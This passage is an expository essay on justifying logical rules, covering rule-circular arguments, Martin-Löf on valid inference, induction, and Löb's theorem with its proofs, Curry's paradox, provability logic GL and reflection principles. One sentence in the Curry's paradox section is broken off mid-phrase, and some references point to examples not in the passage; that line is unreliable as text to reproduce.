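This standard may be unfair, because any attempt to justify a basic rule of logic seems to run into a similar problem. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple argument in geometry but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise linking the first three to the conclusion, and so on without end. However many premises a reasoner accepts, drawing the conclusion from them is still a separate step.

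When Achilles turns an ordinary rule into a premise, the premise is true and harmless, but it doesn't help him reach the conclusion. Turning the release rule into the premise △A → A is worse, because for the sentence U it leads to a contradiction. We can therefore agree with the Tortoise that a rule differs from the matching implication, and release gives us an extra reason to keep them apart.

An argument that modus ponens is valid can itself use modus ponens. Suppose A and A → B are both true. If both are true, then B is true. So B is true, and modus ponens leads from truths to a truth. The argument does not assume its conclusion, because the validity of modus ponens is not among the premises, but the step to "B is true" applies the rule. In *The Justification of Deduction* (1973), the philosopher of logic Michael Dummett thought that such an argument could not persuade someone who doubted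 the rule, though it might explain to someone who already uses the rule why it works.

Susan Haack replied in 1976 that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. Her example was the fallacious rule that infers A from A → B and B. It would let us infer that it is raining from the premises that rain makes the street wet and that the street is wet. To argue for the rule, suppose A → B and B are both true. Then if A is true, B is true. Since B is true, the fallacious rule lets us infer that A is true. The rule therefore seems to lead from true premises to a true conclusion. If the circular argument for modus ponens supports modus ponens, we need to explain why this one doesn't support the fallacious rule.

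Paul Boghossian tried to do this in *Knowledge of Logic* (2000). He called arguments of this kind rule-circular and held that they can justify a rule only if following the rule is part of understanding the words in it. Someone who never inferred B from A and A → B would not mean "if" by the arrow, but a person can understand the arrow without committing Haack's fallacy. His condition therefore allows a rule-circular argument for modus ponens but not for the fallacy.

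The release rule does fairly well on Boghossian's test. A person who says that we have a conclusive reason to accept A, but declines to accept it, seems not to have understood "conclusive". But the release implication seems just as much part of the meaning of "conclusive reason", and the assertible liar shows that we cannot have it for every sentence. So a principle can seem to belong to the meaning of a word and still be unsafe. Boghossian was aware of the general danger, because one can invent a connective whose defining rules let anything follow from anything, and he restricted his defence to rules that define a genuine concept. The dispute here is over whether the rules for "assertible" define one.

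A rule-circular argument is sometimes avoidable. In *Aspects of a Logical Theory of Assertion and Inference*, Klev considers the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. A quick defence is that a contradiction is never correct, so whenever the premise is correct, the conclusion is too. Klev notes that this defence seems to use the rule itself. His alternative, which may or may not convince, starts from the purpose of making assertions rather than from the rule. A speaker who asserts something undertakes to make good on it if asked. If the speaker asserts something that everyone knows is impossible to make good on, this breaks the terms of the conversation, and the others become free to say anything.

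### The circle in the definition of valid inference

In September 2009 the logician Per Martin-Löf, who developed constructive type theory, was preparing a lecture for a conference in Leiden when he noticed a circle in his definitions. Klev describes the circle in *Martin-Löf on the Validity of Inference*. An inference is valid if we can know the conclusion whenever we know the premises. In mathematics, to know something is to have demonstrated it, and a demonstration is a chain of valid inferences. The definitions of "valid" and "demonstrated" therefore depend on each other.

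The circularity here is in a pair of definitions rather than in an argument for a particular rule, but it arises in a similar way. The definition of an acceptable step presupposes that whole demonstrations are acceptable. Klev mentions that Dag Prawitz, a logician who has worked on the same notions, suggested that the circle might be inevitable but harmless. Martin-Löf wanted to remove it.

Martin-Löf (2015), in *Is Logic Part of Normative Ethics?*, does this by assuming only that other people have asserted the premises and taken responsibility for them. The inference is valid if we can then take responsibility for the conclusion. The definition of "valid" no longer uses "demonstrated", so we can define a demonstration as a chain of valid inferences without circularity. Martin-Löf (2016), in *Judgement and Inference*, contrasts the strong knowledge a demonstration gives with the weak knowledge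 we have on trust, such as most of what we learned at school.

The later version, in *Correctness of Assertion and Validity of Inference* (Martin-Löf 2022), replaces trust with ability. The content of an assertion is a task, which the speaker must carry out on request. An assertion is correct if the speaker knows how to carry out the task, and an inference is valid if its conclusion is correct whenever its premises are. For example, if I know how to produce a proof of "A and B", I can work it out until I have a proof of A paired with a proof of B, then hand over the proof of A. This explains why the inference from "A and B" to A is valid without mentioning a demonstration.

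Klev gives an example close to the elimination rule, in which a person looks up a theorem in a textbook without working through its proof. She knows the theorem in the weak sense because she can refer to the textbook on request. She has passed from "someone has proved A" to A. Martin-Löf's account allows this step but does not count the result as a demonstration, because she relies on the textbook being right. His revision defines validity without circularity, but it leaves open whether a given source of proofs deserves this trust.

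### Using induction to examine induction

Scientific reasoning has the same structure as Dummett's example. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen, and we trust such reasoning because it has worked before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, defends this kind of justification in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). When we ask whether to trust induction, or our own brains, we can only investigate with the brains and methods we have. Even if we handed the question to a computer program, we would still be deciding to trust it. He therefore thinks we should keep examining our methods, using all of our abilities.

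Yudkowsky raises Haack's objection in his own terms. He imagines minds that expect the opposite of what has happened before. Asked why they keep using a method that never works, they reply that it has never worked before. Their method supports itself just as ours does. He uses a simpler example to show how much a prediction depends on the starting assumption. Someone draws three red and six white balls from an urn. If the urn's maker chose the chance of red at random, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, it is 7/11. We cannot tell from the draws alone which assumption to start from.

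He does not claim to refute the imaginary minds. He notes that evolution would have eliminated them, which is a conclusion from induction, and he doubts that philosophers would be satisfied with the advice not to be born with bad assumptions. In a follow-up, *My Kind of Reflection*, he denies that agreement with oneself is a sign of truth. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will a map drawn from imagination and four copies of it. He says he became interested in the question while trying to design an AI that could examine and rewrite its own reasoning methods. Such an AI would have to use induction to judge its own use of induction.

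He still rejects some loops, such as answering "because induction works" when someone asks why induction works. A later commenter on the essay, following a suggestion by Abram Demski, described the difference as one between using a method and mentioning it. We may use induction, on evidence about its past successes, to conclude that it works, but we may not take that conclusion as a premise. This is close to Dummett's distinction, and Haack's objection applies to it too, because her fallacious rule also supports itself through use without appearing among the premises.

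The commenter added that Löb's theorem seems relevant if the idea is phrased as "if induction justifies 'induction works', then 'induction works' is justified". By the theorem, a formal system S that proves □A → A for some sentence A already proves A. A consistent S therefore cannot prove that whatever its rules prove is true. But "induction works" is the weaker claim that inductive conclusions tend to be right, and someone can believe this while expecting some of them to be wrong. Yudkowsky allowed in another 2008 essay, *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, that the theorem might not apply directly to such reasoning. It does apply to any system that satisfies D1 to D3, has the diagonal lemma and includes the claim that everything it proves is true.

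## Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent in S to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that S proves H ↔ □H. He wanted to know whether S proves H or proves neither H nor ¬H.

The equivalence of H and □H does not obviously settle whether S proves H. Since □H is true exactly when S proves H, H is true if S proves it and false otherwise. Neither case leads to a contradiction, whereas a proof of the Gödel sentence G would make S inconsistent. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, note that Henkin did not ask whether S might refute H, and they suggest that he had probably ruled this out. If S proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, which states that S does not prove H. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S would have proved its own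 consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent S.

### Kreisel's answer and Löb's

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula we use to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that S proves P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of S. Halbach and Visser explain two simple formulas, both suggested by Henkin, that show how much this condition allows.

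- Let P(x) be "x is provable and x ≠ t", where t is the code of the sentence P(t). S refutes P(t), because P(t) implies t ≠ t. P still meets Kreisel's condition, because the only sentence it excludes is P(t), which is not a theorem.
- Let P(x) be "x is provable or x = t", where t is again the code of P(t). Now S proves P(t), because t = t. P still meets the condition, because the only sentence it adds is P(t), which is a theorem.

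In both cases P(t) applies a "provability" formula to its own code, yet S refutes one sentence and proves the other. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "x is provable or x = t" expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even though the two are true of the same numbers. Kreisel had left the question open for the ordinary formula, which □ abbreviates here.

Martin Löb, at the University of Leeds, answered Henkin's question in a lecture in 1954 and in print the following year, showing that S proves H. Löb reports in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that his argument at first dealt only with H and that the journal's referee suggested a more general statement. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

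Löb's answer holds for every formula that satisfies D1 to D3. It does not apply to the first of the two formulas above, because that formula fails D2. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), Kreisel later regarded his examples as a methodological mistake. He then proposed that a formula should count as a provability predicate only if the system can verify conditions like Löb's.

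### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

Conversely, if S proves A, then it also proves □A → A, because A implies □A → A whatever □A means. So S proves □A → A exactly when it proves A.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. Applying the lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then A" gives a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to □ψ → A. Every line in the middle column below is a theorem of S.

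| Line | Theorem of S | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | the assumption of Löb's theorem |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □A | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → A | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ | lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | A | lines 8 and 10 |

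Lines 2 to 7 show how to turn a proof of ψ into a proof of A. Combining the proof of ψ with line 2 gives a proof of □ψ → A. Checking the proof of ψ step by step gives a proof of □ψ. Modus ponens then gives a proof of A. S can prove this without line 1, so line 7 holds for every sentence A, true or false.

The proof uses the assumption only in line 8, to pass from "A is provable" to A. Line 8 is also the right-hand side of line 2, so S proves ψ. S can then verify that proof and derive □ψ, and A follows from line 8.

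The proof also gives a method for turning any proof of □A → A in S into a proof of A, by adding the remaining lines. The program that was meant to accept A after proving □A needs this implication to do so. If it finds a proof of the implication in S, it can use the method to construct a proof of A and no longer needs □A. A version of the theorem also holds for proofs of bounded length.

Löb's theorem implies that S proves Henkin's sentence H. S proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H. The same argument applies to every sentence that S proves equivalent to its own provability, however we constructed it. Halbach and Visser point out that this robustness is unusual. For example, whether S proves a sentence that asserts its own truth as a Σ1 sentence depends on details such as how we code formulas as numbers.

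### Curry's paradox

At the end of his paper, again following the referee's suggestion, Löb turned his method into a paradox about truth. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "if this sentence is ...".

Let B be the sentence "If B is true, then A holds." Suppose that B is true. Then what B states is the case, and since B is true, A holds. This proves that if B is true, then A holds, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A holds. The argument works for every A, including "0 = 1".

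This is Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), it needs only "if" and no negation. Löb suggested that it could therefore be used to test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for "not".

The sentence ψ is B with "provable" in place of "true". In the paradox, we passed from "B is true" to what B states, and nobody who understands "true" would normally object. The corresponding step for provability would be the soundness implication □ψ → ψ, which we cannot assume S proves. From □ψ, the conditions D1 to D3 lead only to □A, at line 7, whereas the paradox would already have reached A.

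Getting from □A to A requires the soundness implication □A → A, which Löb's theorem assumes for one particular A. The reasoning of the paradox is therefore harmless for provability, because it proves A only when S already proves □A → A. If S proved this implication for every sentence, the same reasoning would prove every sentence.

When A is ⊥, the sentence □ψ → A becomes ¬□ψ, so ψ is equivalent to its own unprovability, as Gödel's sentence is.

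### A second proof, from Gödel's second theorem

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, applied to an extension of S. Suppose that S proves □A → A, and let S⁻ be S with the extra axiom ¬A. Since S⁻ proves both □A → A and ¬A, it proves ¬□A, which states that A has no proof in S.

If S⁻ were inconsistent, then S would prove ¬A → ⊥, and hence A. This reasoning only rearranges proofs, so S can formalize it and prove that if A has no proof in S, then S⁻ is consistent. S⁻ extends S and proves that A has no proof in S, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S⁻ is therefore inconsistent, so S proves A.

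*Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof but goes straight from ¬□A to the inconsistency of S⁻, omitting the rearrangement of proofs. That step is needed because □ refers to proofs in S, while Gödel's theorem must be applied to provability in S⁻.

Nobody is certain who found this proof. Koskensilta (2012) notes in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a thread on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, that George Boolos credited Saul Kripke and Torkel Franzén credited Kreisel. Smorynski (2012) replied that the earliest discovery he knew of was Kripke's, in 1967. Dana Scott had told him that Kreisel had found the proof decades earlier, but when Smorynski wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it.

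Deriving Gödel's second theorem from Löb's is shorter than the reverse. Suppose S proves its own consistency, which is equivalent to the soundness implication for ⊥. By Löb's theorem, S proves ⊥, so S is inconsistent. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) presents Gödel's theorem as a corollary of Löb's. The derivation is not circular, because the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem does not use Gödel's. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) notes that a course could prove Löb's theorem first.

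### A false sentence and an open conjecture

First let A be 0 = 1. A consistent S cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", even though this implication is true because its first half is false. The same holds for any sentence that S refutes, such as 2 + 2 = 5. If S proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So S cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable in S, even though it proves that 2 + 2 is not 5.

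Let S be PA and let A be Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in October 2026. We have a good argument that if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Suppose PA proves it but it is false. Then some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. PA can prove this by checking all pairs of smaller numbers, so PA also refutes the conjecture and is therefore inconsistent.

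PA can carry out this whole argument. It therefore proves

Con(PA) → (□A → A).

It lacks only the premise Con(PA). Löb's theorem implies that no other argument in PA can do without this premise and still leave the conjecture undecided, because any proof of □A → A in PA, however indirect, can be converted into a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

Anyone who believes that PA is consistent therefore already has reason to accept □A → A. But we do not know whether PA proves this implication, because we do not know whether PA proves the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, so PA, if consistent, proves neither the conjecture nor the implication. If the conjecture is true but PA does not prove it, the implication is also true but unprovable in PA.

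### Why the deduction theorem does not give a contradiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* presents the proof as a series of drawings and ends with a puzzle. The puzzle uses the deduction theorem, a standard result of logic. By this theorem, if adding an assumption X to a system lets us prove Y, then the original system proves X → Y.

Löb's theorem seems to let us prove A whenever we have □A → A. So the deduction theorem seems to give

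(□A → A) → A

for every A. By ordinary logic, this implies ¬□A → A, so every unprovable sentence is true. Now take 2 = 1 for A. Since 2 = 1 is unprovable, 2 = 1.

The conclusion is false, and the argument first goes wrong at the displayed formula. That formula is equivalent to "A is true or A is provable", which is false whenever A is a false sentence that S does not prove. With ⊥ for A, it is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that S is inconsistent, which a Σ1-sound S does not prove. Some readers blamed the last step instead, and they were right that PA cannot prove that 2 = 1 is unprovable, but the error occurs before that step.

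The error is in the use of the deduction theorem. Löb's theorem applies when S already proves □A → A. The deduction theorem would need a proof of A in the system formed by adding □A → A to S as an axiom. We call this system S⁺ and write □⁺ for provability in it.

If we run the eleven-line proof in S⁺, the added axiom gives us line 1, and every line up to ψ at line 9 goes through. But some of these lines depend on the axiom, so we have proved ψ in S⁺, not in S. The proof stops at line 10, where we need □ψ, which states that S proves ψ, to derive A from line 8. D1 for S⁺ gives us only □⁺ψ, which states that S⁺ proves ψ.

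Replacing □ by □⁺ throughout does not help, because line 1 would then have to be □⁺A → A, and the added axiom is only □A → A. The version with □⁺ is stronger, because A may be provable in S⁺ but not in S. One reader checked this with ⊥ for A. PA with the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ is PA with Con(PA). This theory is consistent, so it does not prove ⊥.

Yudkowsky's answer was that step 8 of his ten-step proof fails, because it applies D1 to a result that depends on the assumption. Another reader, Larry D'Anna, preferred to say that Löb's theorem only establishes that if S proves □A → A, then S proves A, and that it never gave us a proof of A from □A → A. Both diagnoses are correct, but I think the first is more useful because it identifies what changes when we add the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the matching restriction in modal logic, where the rule corresponding to D1 applies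 only to derivations without assumptions.

We can also construct the system that the puzzle seems to describe. The diagonal lemma lets us add to S an axiom about the enlarged system itself, "if this enlarged system proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system proves A, so by the deduction theorem, S proves that the new axiom implies A. This causes no paradox, because S can verify the enlarged system's proof of A and therefore proves that the enlarged system proves A. The new axiom is thus equivalent to A in S, and S has in effect proved only that A implies A. If A is 2 = 1, the enlarged system proves 2 = 1 and is inconsistent.

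### The internal form

The correct implication has a □ on both sides:

□(□A → A) → □A.

This is the internal form of Löb's theorem. The theorem is a claim in English about what S proves, and the internal form is the corresponding sentence of arithmetic. S proves it for every A.

One way to show this is to repeat the whole proof of Löb's theorem inside S. Halbach and Visser give a shorter proof that applies the theorem to its internal form. Let L be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that S proves □L → L. So suppose □L and □(□A → A). We need to derive □A.

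1. D3 turns □(□A → A) into □□(□A → A).
2. By D2, this and □L give □□A.
3. By D2 again, □□A and □(□A → A) give □A.

These temporary assumptions are safe because D2 and D3 are implications that S proves, and we did not apply D1 to anything that depends on the assumptions. So S proves □L → L, and therefore proves L.

When A is ⊥, the internal form states that if S proves its own consistency, then S is inconsistent. So S proves Gödel's second theorem about itself, although it cannot prove the theorem's condition, that S is consistent.

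The internal form also helps show that ψ is equivalent in S to the soundness implication □A → A, which does not refer to itself. Write R for this implication. The internal form gives □R → □A, and S also proves □A → □R, because A implies R. So □R and □A are equivalent in S, and R is equivalent to □R → A. This is the equivalence that defined ψ, with R in its place. In the mid-1970s, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed that sentences defined by equivalences of this kind are unique up to provable equivalence, so ψ is equivalent in S to R. When A is ⊥, this means that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(S).

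### The logic GL and Solovay's theorem

Much of the reasoning so far has treated □ as a symbol with a few rules, without looking at how Prf works. Logicians call the resulting system GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives and □. It has these axioms and rules:

- every formula whose form makes it true in ordinary propositional logic, such as p → p;
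- □(p → q) → (□p → □q), the counterpart of D2;
- □(□p → p) → □p, the internal form of Löb's theorem;
- modus ponens, and the rule that if A is a theorem of GL, so is □A, the counterpart of D1.

GL does not need D3 as an axiom, because it can be derived from the others, as de Jongh showed. The derivation substitutes "p and □p" for p in the Löb axiom. The antecedent of the resulting implication follows from □p by the counterparts of D1 and D2. So □p implies □(p and □p), and hence □□p.

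According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Löb axiom first appeared in this form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

Finite trees provide a test for whether a formula is a theorem of GL. At each point of a tree, every letter is either true or false. □A is true at a point if A is true at all points above it, however far up. If a point has nothing above it, □A is true there for every A, even ⊥. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every such tree.

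The trees illustrate why the Löb axiom holds. Suppose □A is false at some point. Then A is false at some point above it. Because the tree is finite, we can choose such a point w so that A is true at every point above w. Then □A is true at w and A is false there, so □A → A is false at w. Hence □(□A → A) is false at the starting point.

The formula □p → p is not a theorem of GL. It fails in a one-point tree where p is false, because □p is true there.

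So far, GL is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols. To compare it with PA, we replace each letter in a formula with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence we can obtain from it this way. One direction is straightforward, since PA satisfies all the axioms and rules of GL. For the other, Solovay took a formula that GL does not prove and a finite tree that refutes it, then used sentences of arithmetic that imitate the tree to turn the formula into a sentence PA does not prove.

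For example, □p ∨ □¬p means "p is provable or its negation is provable". A tree refutes this formula if its lowest point has two points above it, with p true at one and false at the other. Solovay's theorem therefore gives an arithmetical sentence A for which PA does not prove □A ∨ □¬A. PA can neither prove nor refute A, because by D1 either proof would let PA prove the disjunction. This is another way to prove Gödel's first theorem.

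Solovay's theorem shows that GL includes every principle that can be expressed with □ and the propositional connectives and for which PA proves every instance. D1 to D3 and Löb's theorem therefore capture everything of this form that PA can prove about its own provability. GL does not cover principles that need quantifiers, such as "for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)". It also omits some true principles, such as □A → A, which is true for every A if PA is sound.

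According to the entry *Provability Logic* on Encyclopedia.com, the theorem extends to any Σ1-sound system that contains a weak form of induction and proves that 2ˣ exists for every x. PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) shows why Σ1-soundness matters. It proves □⊥ about itself, although □⊥ is not a theorem of GL. Löb's theorem still holds for this unsound system, because its proof requires only D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma.

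In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report the first machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem that they know of. They completed it in Lean in April 2025. They also checked Gödel's second theorem for arithmetic itself. Earlier machine-checked versions had assumed some necessary facts as axioms or used finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi first proved the incompleteness theorems for any predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, then showed that the standard provability predicate satisfies them. They list closure under the elimination rule as a separate condition and use it to show that S does not refute Gödel's sentence.

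## What a system can prove about its own rules

By Löb's theorem, S proves □A → A only when it already proves A. S can still prove a good deal about its rules, including D2, □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which states that modus ponens preserves provability. In *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, Henk and Pakhomov (2016) note that A and B in D2 can be variables, so a single theorem covers all formulas.

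D2 establishes that modus ponens preserves provability, not that it preserves truth. PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) added also proves D2 for its own provability predicate, and D2 holds even in an inconsistent system, where every formula has a proof. For any two particular sentences A and B, S can prove that modus ponens preserves truth, because "if A → B and A, then B" is a theorem of propositional logic. But a statement about all sentences has to refer to them by their codes, so S would need a formula True(x) that expresses truth.

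### Truth predicates for sentences of limited complexity

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that arithmetic has no formula True(x) that works as a truth predicate for its own sentences. Suppose S proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which S proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). S would then prove L ↔ ¬L, so S would be inconsistent.

The argument does not rule out a truth predicate for a limited class of sentences. Logicians classify sentences by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate at the front. A Σ1 sentence has only "there is", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y …". For example, "there are only finitely many twin primes" is Σ2, because it means there is an x such that for every y above x, y and y + 2 are not both prime. A Σ3 sentence has one more alternation, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent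 to a Σn sentence for some n.

For each n, arithmetic has a partial truth predicate Trₙ, and PA proves Trₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every Σₙ sentence A. Tr₁ holds of a Σ₁ sentence when some number passes the check the sentence describes. Arithmetic can express this because it can describe computations. Tr₂ holds of "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)" when there is an x for which Tr₁ does not hold of the Σ₁ sentence "some y fails R(x, y)". We define Tr₃ from Tr₂ in the same way.

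Each step adds a quantifier, so this construction never gives one formula that works for every n. We can write Tr₅ or Tr₁₀₀, but the n in Trₙ cannot be a variable inside a sentence of arithmetic. Tarski's argument does not rule out these predicates. It needs Trₙ(⌜L⌝) ↔ L to hold for a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬Trₙ(⌜L⌝), but L is not in Σn form, so Trₙ(⌜L⌝) ↔ L need not hold.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) lists other facts that PA proves about Trₙ. Within its range, Trₙ handles "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers correctly, and if the premises of modus ponens satisfy Trₙ, so does the conclusion. PA therefore proves that modus ponens preserves truth, but separately for each level of complexity.

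### Proving each finite part sound

For any finite list F of axioms of PA, PA proves that F is consistent. This result goes back to Andrzej Mostowski in 1952. The proof has five steps.

1. Choose n large enough for Trₙ to cover every formula that the argument needs.
2. PA proves that each axiom in F satisfies Trₙ, because it proves both the axiom A and the equivalence Trₙ(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.
3. PA proves that the rules of logic lead only from formulas that satisfy Trₙ to formulas that satisfy Trₙ.
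4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of a proof from F satisfies Trₙ.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, so no proof from F ends with it.

The first step needs care because a proof from F can pass through formulas much more complicated than its axioms or conclusion. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sketches a version in which the truth predicate depends on the derivation. That works for one derivation at a time, but a single PA proof about all derivations from F needs one fixed n. The usual remedy is Gerhard Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which PA can prove. It lets us rewrite any derivation so that it contains only subformulas of its axioms and conclusion.

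The fourth step applies induction to a formula that contains Trₙ, and this formula gets more complicated as n grows. PA has all the induction axioms this requires, but F has only finitely many, so the proof that F is consistent generally uses axioms outside F.

The same argument shows more than consistency. If we choose n large enough to cover a sentence A as well, the last line of any proof of A from F satisfies Trₙ, so A holds. PA therefore proves "if F proves A, then A" for every finite F and every A, including sentences that PA does not prove.

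Löb's theorem does not rule out this implication, because the system that proves it is stronger than the system it describes. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) states a version of the theorem for two systems, U and T. If every theorem of U is a theorem of T, and U proves "if T proves A, then A", then U proves A. The first condition fails when U is PA and T is F.

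The program in the opening example can use this result. Suppose it proves in PA that Goldbach's conjecture follows from ten particular axioms of PA, without finding the derivation. PA also proves that if those ten axioms prove the conjecture, the conjecture is true. The program can therefore derive the conjecture by modus ponens, without a new rule. It needs a new rule only when it has proved that some proof in PA exists but has no limit on the axioms that the proof uses.

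The same is true of set theory. Grobner sketches the argument for ZF, the standard axioms for sets, and for its extensions, such as ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) calls a theory reflexive if it proves the consistency of all its finite parts, and notes that most natural theories without a finite list of axioms are reflexive. A consistent S with only finitely many axioms cannot be reflexive, because it is one of its own finite parts and would have to prove its own consistency.

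### Why the finite parts do not add up

Any proof of 0 = 1 in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so if every finite part of PA is consistent, PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication. For each finite part, PA can also prove that the part is consistent. But there are infinitely many of these proofs, with different truth predicates and induction axioms, and a proof of Con(PA) would have to be a single finite sequence of lines.

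For each of its finite parts, PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) proves that part consistent, because, as Henk and Pakhomov note, every consistent extension of PA in the same language is reflexive. The system also proves that it is inconsistent as a whole, and hence that some finite part of it is inconsistent. These results don't contradict each other, because the system never proves any particular finite part inconsistent.

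*A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) answers whether a better choice of predicate could give a single proof. It covers theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers, and the argument carries over to PA. Suppose PA proved "every axiom of PA satisfies True" for some formula True(x). That proof would use only finitely many axioms. Suppose also that one finite list of axioms is enough to derive A from True(⌜A⌝) for every axiom A of PA. The two lists can be combined, with enough arithmetic added to recognize axioms of PA. For any axiom A, the combined list proves that A is an axiom, so that A satisfies True, and therefore A itself. A finite list of axioms would then prove everything that PA proves.

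If PA is consistent, no finite set of its axioms proves all its theorems. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) points out that this follows from Mostowski's result that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. If one such set F proved every theorem of PA, it would also prove that F is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

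Even a cautious way of combining the parts of PA gives a consistency statement that PA, if consistent, cannot prove. Henk and Pakhomov study a computable function f that grows so fast that PA cannot prove that its computation always halts. They define a version of PA that allows induction for Σn formulas only if the computation of f(n) halts. It halts for every n, so the restriction removes nothing, but PA cannot prove this. For suitable f, the statement that the restricted version is consistent lies strictly between PA and Con(PA) in strength.

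### Every instance provable, but not the general statement

The clearest example of the gap needs no truth predicates. Let N(g) be the formula "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves the statement "for every number g, S proves N(g)", by an argument Weaver gives that can be formalized in S.

- Suppose g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A finite computation can check this, and a written record of the computation gives a proof of N(g) in S.
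- Suppose g does code a proof of 0 = 1. Then S is inconsistent and proves every sentence. Adding a few lines to the proof coded by g gives a proof of N(g).

In both cases S proves N(g), so S proves "for every g, □N(g)". The second case never arises if S is consistent. S cannot rule it out, but the proof still works because the conclusion holds in that case too.

The sentence "for every g, N(g)" is Con(S), which a consistent S cannot prove. So no consistent S of this kind can always infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver used this example to answer Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who had asked whether one could design a system that can always make this inference.

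The elimination rule for single sentences adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound S, because S already proves any sentence the rule yields. The corresponding rule for general statements would add Con(S) to every consistent S, even a sound one. A program could find a proof in S of N(g) for any given g, but it would never find one proof in S that covers every g, so searching could not replace this rule.

Grobner explains the gap with models, the structures in which a system's axioms hold. The argument adds to S the axioms ¬Con(S), N(0), N(1), N(2) and so on. If these led to a contradiction, the derivation would use only finitely many of the sentences N(g), all of which S already proves. S would then refute ¬Con(S), which a consistent S does not do. The enlarged system is therefore consistent and has a model. In this model, no ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but an additional element, called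 a nonstandard number, satisfies the formula for being such a code, although it does not correspond to any finite sequence of formulas. The axioms of S cannot exclude such elements, so a statement about "every g" in S is stronger than all its instances together.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Artemov concludes from this that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem. He accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but he denies that Con(PA) is what Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert was concerned with actual derivations, which all have ordinary numbers as codes. Artemov therefore takes the right formal counterpart to be the infinite list N(0), N(1), N(2) and so on. He counts the list as proved if we have a computable function that turns each g into a proof of N(g), together with a proof in PA that the function always succeeds. He calls this pair a selector proof.

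His own function uses partial truth predicates. Given the code of a derivation, it measures the complexity of the formulas and chooses a predicate Trₙ that covers them. It then constructs a proof that every line satisfies Trₙ, and therefore that the last line is not 0 = 1. Because the function can choose a different predicate for each derivation, it doesn't need a truth predicate for all sentences, which PA lacks.

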